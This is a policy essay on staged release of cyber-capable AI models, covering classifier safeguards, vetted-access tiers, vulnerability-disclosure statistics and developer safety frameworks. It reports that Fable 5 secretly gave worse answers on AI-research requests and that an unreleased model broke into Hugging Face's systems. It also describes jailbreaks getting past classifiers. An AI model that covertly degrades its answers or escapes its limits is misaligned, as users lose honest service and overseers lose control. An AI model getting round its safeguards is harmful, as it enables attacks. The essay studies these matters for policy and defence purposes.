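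Many other organisations had wanted access, and some had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The objection behind that headline is that competitive advantage in security, which used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, now also depends on being allowed to use an AI company's best model. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access could help them against competitors who had to wait. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also became launch partners, sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Axios also noted that selective access lets AI companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

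Anthropic defends its choice by its criterion, which put first the organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. This explains why a maintainer of widely used software should come before a small security start-up, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since Anthropic both estimates the harm and sells the product. The company partly conceded this in April, when it suggested that an independent body bringing together businesses and governments might eventually be the best home for such projects.

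### One model, two products

Anthropic's statements about its safeguards changed quickly in the two weeks before the public release. On 28 May, the company reported "swift progress" on safeguards and planned to offer Mythos-level models to all customers within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 2 June, it wrote that it did not yet have safeguards robust enough for such a release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June.

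Anthropic probably settled for safeguards on Fable 5 that were strong but imprecise. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company tuned them conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had by then been on sale for almost seven weeks, which lowered the marginal risk of releasing Fable 5 and raised the commercial cost of waiting.

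Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Classifiers check whether each request to Fable 5 concerns cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation. If they flag a request, the system either refuses it or passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and notifies the user. Anthropic's guide for software developers, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, confirms that Mythos 5 lacks these classifiers. Because the classifiers are separate from the model, Anthropic can tighten or loosen restrictions without retraining the model, and can give vetted customers more access by turning some of the classifiers off. But anyone who gets past the classifiers has access to the full model.

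Passing a request to a weaker model is only as safe as that model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. But *How Anthropic's two tier AI access strategy works*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, reports that Opus 4.8 scored 40.0% on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. A model that scores 40% can do some damage, so Opus 4.8 needs its own safeguards.

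#### A rehearsal on weaker models

Anthropic had first tested its safeguards on Opus models. In April it said it would launch new safeguards with an upcoming Opus model, so that it could refine them on something less dangerous than Mythos Preview. A weaker model does less harm when a classifier misses a harmful request. The developer can still learn which innocent requests the classifier blocks and how people try to defeat it. In mid-April, Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals could request lighter blocking. Opus 4.7 was the first model it covered. The trial on Opus models therefore lasted about eight weeks.

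The rehearsal on a weaker model didn't catch every jailbreak, or way of getting round the safeguards. Within days of the launch, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both new models after someone found one. A rehearsal may miss jailbreaks because attackers have less reason to work hard on a weaker model, and because a stronger model can do more with a fragment of a dangerous task that looks harmless by itself.

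#### How well the classifiers work

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct and mistaken interventions, so the share of sessions with a wrongly blocked request can't be higher. It also averages over all users, most of whom never ask about security. If 20 of every 1,000 sessions were legitimate security work, and the classifiers interrupted all 20 plus 25 harmless sessions of other kinds, the overall rate would be 4.5%, still below 5%, even though every security professional had been blocked.

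For most other work, the loss in performance seems small. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

SoftwareSeni reports that Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks when its classifiers were set to block. The other published figure on resistance to misuse concerns the jailbreak behind the June withdrawal. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when the models returned on 1 July, Fable 5 had a new classifier that stops this technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence about new ones. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts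 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer therefore has to notice the attempts and close the account, which is a reason for Anthropic's rule of keeping business customers' data from these models for 30 days.

#### The hidden limit on AI research

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on helping users build highly capable AI. When a user asked for help with, for example, designing the infrastructure to train a large model, the system deliberately gave worse answers without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that the policy analyst Dean W. Ball called the secrecy "shockingly hostile" and that Anthropic soon changed the rule. The system now openly refuses such requests or sends them to the weaker model, as it does in biology and cybersecurity.

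The change addressed the secrecy but left the limit in place. The Batch objected that a company shouldn't stop customers from using its product to build a competing one, and compared the limit to Microsoft forbidding people to write rival software on Windows. The comparison is fair with respect to competition, but it leaves out that help with AI research can speed up the arrival of more dangerous models, which Windows doesn't do. The same limit serves safety and protects Anthropic's lead, and customers can't tell how much each purpose influenced the decision.

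### Giving people the results without the model

In August Anthropic widened access to Claude Mythos 5 without adding direct users. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the danger is greatest when a user can steer the model towards harmful ends, and that someone who can only receive a suggested patch or a security alert is much less able to do harm. Anthropic therefore began using Mythos 5 to run the scans in Claude Security, its code-scanning product. A customer chooses the code to scan, and the product returns each flaw with severity and confidence ratings and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch, and the customer cannot ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit.

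This is close to the limit of staging by ability, and it suits defenders who lack the staff to run a powerful model themselves. It doesn't prevent all misuse, because attackers can also use a list of flaws. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on customers scanning only code they own.

It also gave Anthropic's product a lead over others. Claude Security had Mythos 5 on the day of the announcement, while security companies that wanted it in their own tools were told it was coming soon. Under the rules that followed in October, an outside company may apply to sell a defensive product built on the models if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can type requests to the model. The same limit applies to Claude Security's scans, which supports the safety argument, but Anthropic sets the rules for companies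 that compete with its own product.

### The three tiers of October

By autumn it made little sense to restrict only the Mythos models, because Claude Opus 5.5, from a supposedly safer line, outscored Mythos 5.1 on two of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. With safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% and 81.3%, against 61.7% and 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that all the company's generally available models now block most cybersecurity work. The expanded programme unlocks this work for approved users on the Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models, so users need approval for it whichever model they use.

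| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised trial attacks, exploit development | Authorised trial attacks on critical systems, such as power grids or payments between banks |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
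| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None set |

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual seeking Defense Access needs a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, describe its security work, and confirm that its staff log in with more than a password. From 15 December 2026, the login method must also resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up their credentials.

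Red Team Access is for people whose job is to attack systems with the owner's permission. Anthropic asks applicants for evidence of competence as well as identity. A testing firm can offer a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply evidence such as a client reference from the past 12 months. Every organisation in this tier must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its testers use.

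Applicants for Specialized Access have to explain what they can't do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant. Running a power grid doesn't qualify an applicant by itself. However, existing Glasswing members, which Anthropic had picked in the spring, moved to this tier when the scheme began, so they remained among the first to get access.

No tier permits extortion, election interference, physical damage or the mass destruction of data. The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, and life scientists have a separate verification programme. Anthropic continued the arrangement in November, offering Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 to users approved under either programme (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

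### OpenAI's and Google's versions

OpenAI already had a vetting scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 30 April, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). The newsletter quoted a TechCrunch headline about the irony of this, since OpenAI had earlier criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos. But OpenAI began with a wide release of GPT-5.5, whereas Anthropic began with a closed group and added a public version later.

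OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and illustrates them with a security flaw that was already public. The default GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for the flaw and offers a harmless alternative, such as a program that checks whether a system is affected. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit but declines to test it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a small group that includes defenders of critical infrastructure, carries out the test. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

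OpenAI's entry requirements resemble Anthropic's. Individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. Organisations can instead confirm that their own sign-on system resists phishing. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* bars customers from sharing access with outside users or building it into products for them, whereas Anthropic approves some such products case by case.

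Google was a launch partner in Glasswing and also ran narrower programmes of its own. In 2025 it offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, free to selected organisations, professionals and non-profits for research. Later that year it announced CodeMender, a system that repairs flaws in open-source software. Google's researchers reviewed each patch before sending it to the project, so the projects received results without using the model, much as Claude Security's customers would in 2026.

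In all these schemes, identity checks can establish who is using a model, but not which systems they are targeting or whether the owner has agreed. OpenAI wants more confidence about all three. For the last two, a developer depends largely on the user's word and on monitoring, so a dishonest employee of an approved firm is harder to stop than an anonymous criminal. Identity checks do give the developer someone to hold responsible afterwards, and they can be quick. The security researcher who writes AppSec Santa was blocked in the morning and had Anthropic's approval by the afternoon.

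### Those who wait longest

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had given access to about 200 organisations. Even if only 200,000 needed the tools, that would be about one in a thousand.

Anthropic's main reply is that the benefits reach many people who don't have access themselves. Most of the organisations added in June provide critical infrastructure to many countries beyond the 15 or so where they have their headquarters, and Anthropic said it intended to extend its geographical reach much further. In August it created a $35 million fund, paid in credits, for groups that help secure open-source software. In October Anthropic (2026) added free regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to defenders of power, water and transport systems.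 Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. Individuals on an ordinary paid plan can also apply for Defense Access.

This reply is convincing for software used worldwide, but weaker for a town's water company that runs old equipment with custom-built controls, because no partner abroad is examining that code. Such a company may have no security team to describe in an application and nobody to act on a list of flaws. Access can also depend on nationality. When the US government lifted its export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic first restored access for a set of US organisations. A defender in a poorer country therefore depends on a foreign company's judgement and a foreign government's consent, while an attacker can wait for the next open-weight model.

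### Taking a step back

Developers can also narrow access through an interface after granting it, and the rules for a single customer are fairly clear. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it can remove customers that serve outside clients without approval. If an organisation in either of the upper tiers exceeds its permitted number of users on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

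No comparable rule exists for a whole model. The only full reversal so far came from the government, in June. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic itself would pause the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Fable 5.2, released three weeks before the announcement, stays on sale. Because the pause covers only general release, Anthropic could still give a new model to vetted users, returning to the April arrangement in which specialists had a model that the public couldn't use.

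The pause reverses Anthropic's choice in June to accept imprecise classifiers so that it could release quickly. It may be hard to end, because the classifiers must improve just to keep the risk at its current level. If a new model makes each successful misuse twice as damaging, the classifiers must let through half as many dangerous requests. Blocking more broadly would achieve that, but it would also block more legitimate requests. Anthropic therefore needs classifiers that are better at distinguishing attackers from defenders, even though both ask for much the same thing.

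## Does early access for defenders make a later release safer?

Restricting a model gives defenders time to repair flaws before a rival releases something comparable without strong safeguards. For Claude Mythos Preview, that period lasted less than five months. If defenders have repaired the important flaws by then, attackers who use the new model will find less to exploit. Otherwise, the restriction has mostly postponed the danger. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme, is the best-documented test of this idea so far, and it has uncovered flaws much faster than they have been repaired.

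### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner makes the general argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes between overseeing the most advanced models, whoever builds them, and keeping a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, from people who would misuse it. The most advanced models stay expensive, so governments can keep track of the few developers that can afford them. But the cost of reproducing a given ability keeps falling, and a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, so that inspectors who started by watching enrichment facilities would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land.

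Toner rejects permanent restriction as the answer to misuse. She calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting dangerous abilities earlier. The buffer can therefore begin before the model exists, earlier than any head start defenders get from access to it. Much of the preparation doesn't require the model. Toner's examples include teaching infrastructure companies about likely attacks and planning how the economy would recover from a big one. She warns that the buffer may still be too short, especially if progress is very fast or someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

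*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what society can do with the time that staged release provides. It traces harm through five steps: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use succeeds, and wider damage follows. Staged release slows the second step. Adaptation addresses the last three, on the assumption that the ability will spread, by making dangerous use harder or less attractive (avoidance), making it less likely to succeed (defence), or limiting the damage afterwards (remedy). If a cyberattack threatens to cut off a hospital's electricity, international help in tracking down the attackers is avoidance, repaired software is defence, and a backup generator is remedy.

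Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt, though they point out that society took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking. They also want someone to measure whether each adaptation works. Glasswing is almost entirely defence, so it could repair a lot of software and still leave a water company with no plan for responding to a successful attack.

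### From 10,000 flaws to 629 patches

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. These are the companies' own counts, and outsiders can't check them because the details stay private until users have had time to update. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that the company was in effect asking for trust, and that almost none of the flaws had been patched.

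The model also overstates the severity of some flaws. In open-source software, reviewers had by then assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real flaws, but only 62% as high or critical. If the same rate applied to the 10,000, about 6,200 would be high or critical, although many partners may have checked the severity before reporting it.

The open-source work is easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the findings, and the volunteers or companies that maintain each program then receive a report. The totals for 2 November cover a year of searching by Mythos Preview and other Claude models, so the findings can't all be attributed to restricted access.

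| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |
| Installed by users | No figure |

Slow review and repair are bigger problems than false alarms. The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, though they confirmed 94% of those. Maintainers had patched only 12% of the 5,087 findings reported to them. About 4,100 other confirmed findings don't appear among the reports. Some of those duplicate known bugs, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many real ones.

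According to a message on a mailing list run by the security project Openwall (2026), the dashboard listed 1,596 flaws as reported and 97 (6%) as patched on 22 May. By November the patched share had doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those 23 weeks, the patched total grew by about 23 a week and the reported total by about 149. At 23 patches a week, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years. These figures overstate the danger somewhat, since some reports are false or trivial and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched.

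VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the company's researcher Patrick Garrity, gives a lower count of 217 fixes. That number comes from Anthropic's ledger, which lists findings one by one and is separate from the dashboard (EconoTimes (2026), *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid*). The ledger is probably incomplete. Garrity has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, and he noted in September that the company had not updated the ledger from May until about the start of that month (Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

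The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, which mostly shows that Anthropic had counted bugs twice. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of the company's own findings. Garrity instead took the rise as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Other people do sometimes find and fix flaws first. In June, VulnCheck pointed to several flaws patched before Anthropic's report, and to an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before.

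### Who does the repairs

Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and several asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Organisations that own their code have moved much faster. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. In the three weeks after Claude Security opened to business customers, they used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Nobody outside has checked these counts, and an "issue" may be something minor, but the pattern is believable because a company with paid engineers and control over its own updates can patch without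 waiting for anyone else.

The 2,100 patches came from Claude Opus 4.7, which any customer could use. That weakens the argument that defenders' main problem was a lack of access to the strongest model. For volunteer projects, giving more people Mythos Preview in May would probably have lengthened the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed. Anthropic partly accepted this in June, when it said it would shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the fixes.

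Anthropic's main change for open-source projects since then has been to offer them findings sooner. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human review as the bottleneck and introduces a scanner that sends projects reports no human has reviewed. Anthropic acknowledges in *OSS Scanner* that many projects are already overwhelmed, and intends the service for those that can keep up. The service shifts the work of checking reports from Anthropic's reviewers to maintainers. Of 34 published reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck.

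Curl's maintainers accepted 6 of the 25 reports they had judged, or 24%, compared with 94% for the outside firms. One project is a small sample, and the firms use a different standard, counting a bug as valid even if the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. The maintainers' figure is more useful to a volunteer deciding whether to read the next report.

### Patched but not installed

A patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic publishes no figures on installation. For illustration, if half of the unpatched users update each week, about 5% are still exposed after 30 days, compared with 50% if half update each month.

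Publishing the patch also helps attackers, as Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes showed. Finding and patching a flaw can therefore leave people who are slow to update worse off for a while than if nobody had found it, though the test doesn't prove that criminals use models this way.

The software industry's usual rule is to keep a flaw private for 90 days while the maintainer works on a fix. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, for reports made from January 2027. Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch, down from 45. It is making these changes because it believes a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. It reports that such rediscovery is becoming more common but doesn't give a rate, and the risk of keeping a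 flaw private depends heavily on that rate. If the chance that someone else finds a given flaw is 2% a month, the chance over 90 days is about 6%, but at 20% a month it is about 49%.

A shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers, and if they miss it, attackers get a description of an unfixed flaw. Anthropic had already kept some serious flaws unpublished past the 90-day limit, and in November it gave their maintainers another 30 days. It will agree to longer timelines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard.

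### When the comparable model arrived

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, 143 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. It had at first held them back because the model had become better at finding flaws than planned, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's wider set of cyber tests put GLM-5.3 further behind.

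In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) treat the model's release as the arrival of the models that Glasswing was meant to prepare for. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in Claude's safeguards looking stronger, though anyone with the weights can repeat the GLM half of the test. On 2 November, two months after the weights came out, 88% of the flaws reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch.

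Blanco reports that on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert considered this a point against banning open-weight models. But the lack of reports may not mean much yet, because running GLM-5.3 takes expensive hardware, criminals need time to build tools around a new model, and victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used.

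VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. One was a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let outsiders read its database. Garrity concludes that the danger was overstated. But the count would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws before attackers could use them, so a low count is consistent with either a successful head start or an unnecessary one.

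### What would show that it worked

Some of the repaired flaws were serious. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The maintainers have patched the flaw. The benefit of the head start depends on whether attackers would have found the flaw before anyone else repaired it, which is unknown.

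A practical test would be to run GLM-5.3 on the versions of programs that people had installed in April and at the end of August, and count the flaws it can exploit in each. Researchers would need to do the same for similar programs that Anthropic never scanned, because all software changes over five months. If exploitable flaws fell by 40% in the scanned programs and by 10% in the others, the difference could plausibly be due to early access. The comparison would be more reliable if Anthropic had scanned projects in random order, but it chose the most important ones, which probably have better engineers and attract more attackers.

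This would measure opportunities for attack. Measuring harm would require comparing later break-ins at Glasswing partners with those at similar organisations that had only public models. That comparison would also address Schneier's objection that other models find flaws just as well, and OpenAI's alternative for GPT-5.5, a wide release with safeguards. Anthropic records the date of each finding, so it could already publish how often someone else later reported the same flaw, and how much later.

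### Biology and persuasion

Early access suits software unusually well. A small group maintains each program and can test whether a fix works, then copy it to every user at almost no cost. Some software weaknesses are exceptions. For example, the remedy for the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December is to move to different standards.

In biology, the weakness may be in the human immune system, which nobody can fix with a software update. The defences Toner lists are broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, vaccines that work against many strains, stockpiles of protective equipment, disease monitoring, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A model might help design a drug, but running trials and building factories take much longer than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills. If the lag in biology is similar, open-weight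 models would make a restriction ineffective long before the defence was ready. Security researchers publish weaknesses to put pressure on whoever should fix them, but doing this in biology would be reckless when no fix exists.

In biology, advance warning is more useful than early access to a model. If a government believes a forecast of what models will be able to do, it can stockpile masks or require DNA screening without access to the model. Toner thought the forecast was already clear enough for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had found in its own tests that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

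No small group can make millions of people harder to mislead in the way that a software maintainer can fix a vulnerability. Bernardi and colleagues work through an example in which a campaign of synthetic media aims to mislead voters in an election. They suggest criminal penalties, checks that social media accounts belong to people, records of where a picture came from, public awareness campaigns and, in extreme cases, a rerun of the election. Most of these need laws or the cooperation of many companies, and none requires early access to a particular model. Social media platforms are the closest equivalent to Glasswing's defenders, since they could use early access to train detectors. But OpenAI's best detector for GPT-2 was too inaccurate for this, and a detector can't help when persuasive text is posted from a real person's account with that person's approval.

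## What do developers commit to in advance, and what if a rival moves first?

A developer that waits until a dangerous model is finished to plan safeguards will use up much of its head start planning. A safety framework is meant to prevent this by setting out, in a published policy written before the model exists, which capabilities call for which safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such a policy. The policies began as voluntary promises, though some laws now draw on them.

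Writing rules in advance is harder when other developers are close behind. A company can promise to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready, but a rival may release a similar model without safeguards first. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written provisions for that case.

### Planning for a model nobody has built

A framework starts from capability thresholds, which are abilities that would call for more protection if a future model had them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people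 killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

The thresholds also determine when safeguards must be ready. A High model needs security controls during development. If it is High in biology or cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. If it is High in cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

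Tests show roughly what a model can do today, so a developer needs a safety margin for progress between tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to testing its models every three months, or sooner if their effective compute had grown fourfold. (Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in how efficiently the developer uses it.) The tests were meant to leave a sixfold margin in effective compute before the threshold, so a model that passed would still have a 1.5-fold margin after fourfold growth, when the next test was due.

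Anthropic struggled to meet this standard. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests in 2024 three days late, and that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, which it couldn't predict with confidence using its techniques. It judged the risk to be minimal and dropped the sixfold figure. It also doubled the interval between tests to six months, because the three-month schedule had led to rushed work.

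How long a margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. In an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, a sixfold margin lasts almost ten months. If AI tools doubled the rate of progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the same margin would last less than five months. A developer that tested only every six months could then cross the threshold before its next test. The fourfold trigger would prompt a test after just under four months.

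Anthropic's current policy has no such multiple and instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days to publish one. A change in capability triggers these separate analyses, but they rely on Anthropic to notice the change. OpenAI tests any new deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold it hasn't already prepared for. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capability, since people often find ways to get more out of a model later.

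### What happened when a model reached Critical

OpenAI's framework has no standard for the safeguards a Critical model needs. Until OpenAI specifies one, the framework requires it to "halt further development". The company expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. By 18 August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra met the new security requirements, but a significant amount of other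 work on the model was waiting to move to more secure systems. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold.

So the company did slow down, both because of the threshold and because another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The slowdown also exposed a gap in the framework. OpenAI was working out what a Critical model required when it probably already had one, and it judged for itself whether its new safeguards were good enough for work to continue. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, had already concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

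The April 2025 version still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but said the framework for this was unfinished.

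### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a stricter promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It has revised the policy eight times since then. The main changes were:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with a reasoned case that a model is far from each threshold; keeps the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards |
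| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds thresholds, but drops the promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the current one |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that its current security standard must withstand |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, request outside review of Risk Reports |
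| 3.4, July 2026 | Specifies that AI has not crossed the AI research threshold if it merely keeps progress from slowing down |

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and the policy page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still lists it as the latest.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ended the unconditional promise to pause. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that not even a top-tier state could do catastrophic harm by stealing the weights. For its own part, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and outside review of its reports. It aims to meet the industry recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

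Anthropic says it made the change partly because of a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also had a practical reason, which was that lists of required controls for future models had proved too rigid.

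People who valued the 2023 policy because it constrained Anthropic had reason to be upset. The company acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to. The promise was never completely firm, since Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But it would have had to make that revision in public, when everyone could see why. Under the new policy, it can go ahead without changing anything. On the other hand, a company can explain new rules more honestly if it writes them before it is under pressure, rather than the week a model is due.

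#### Does disclosure make up for it?

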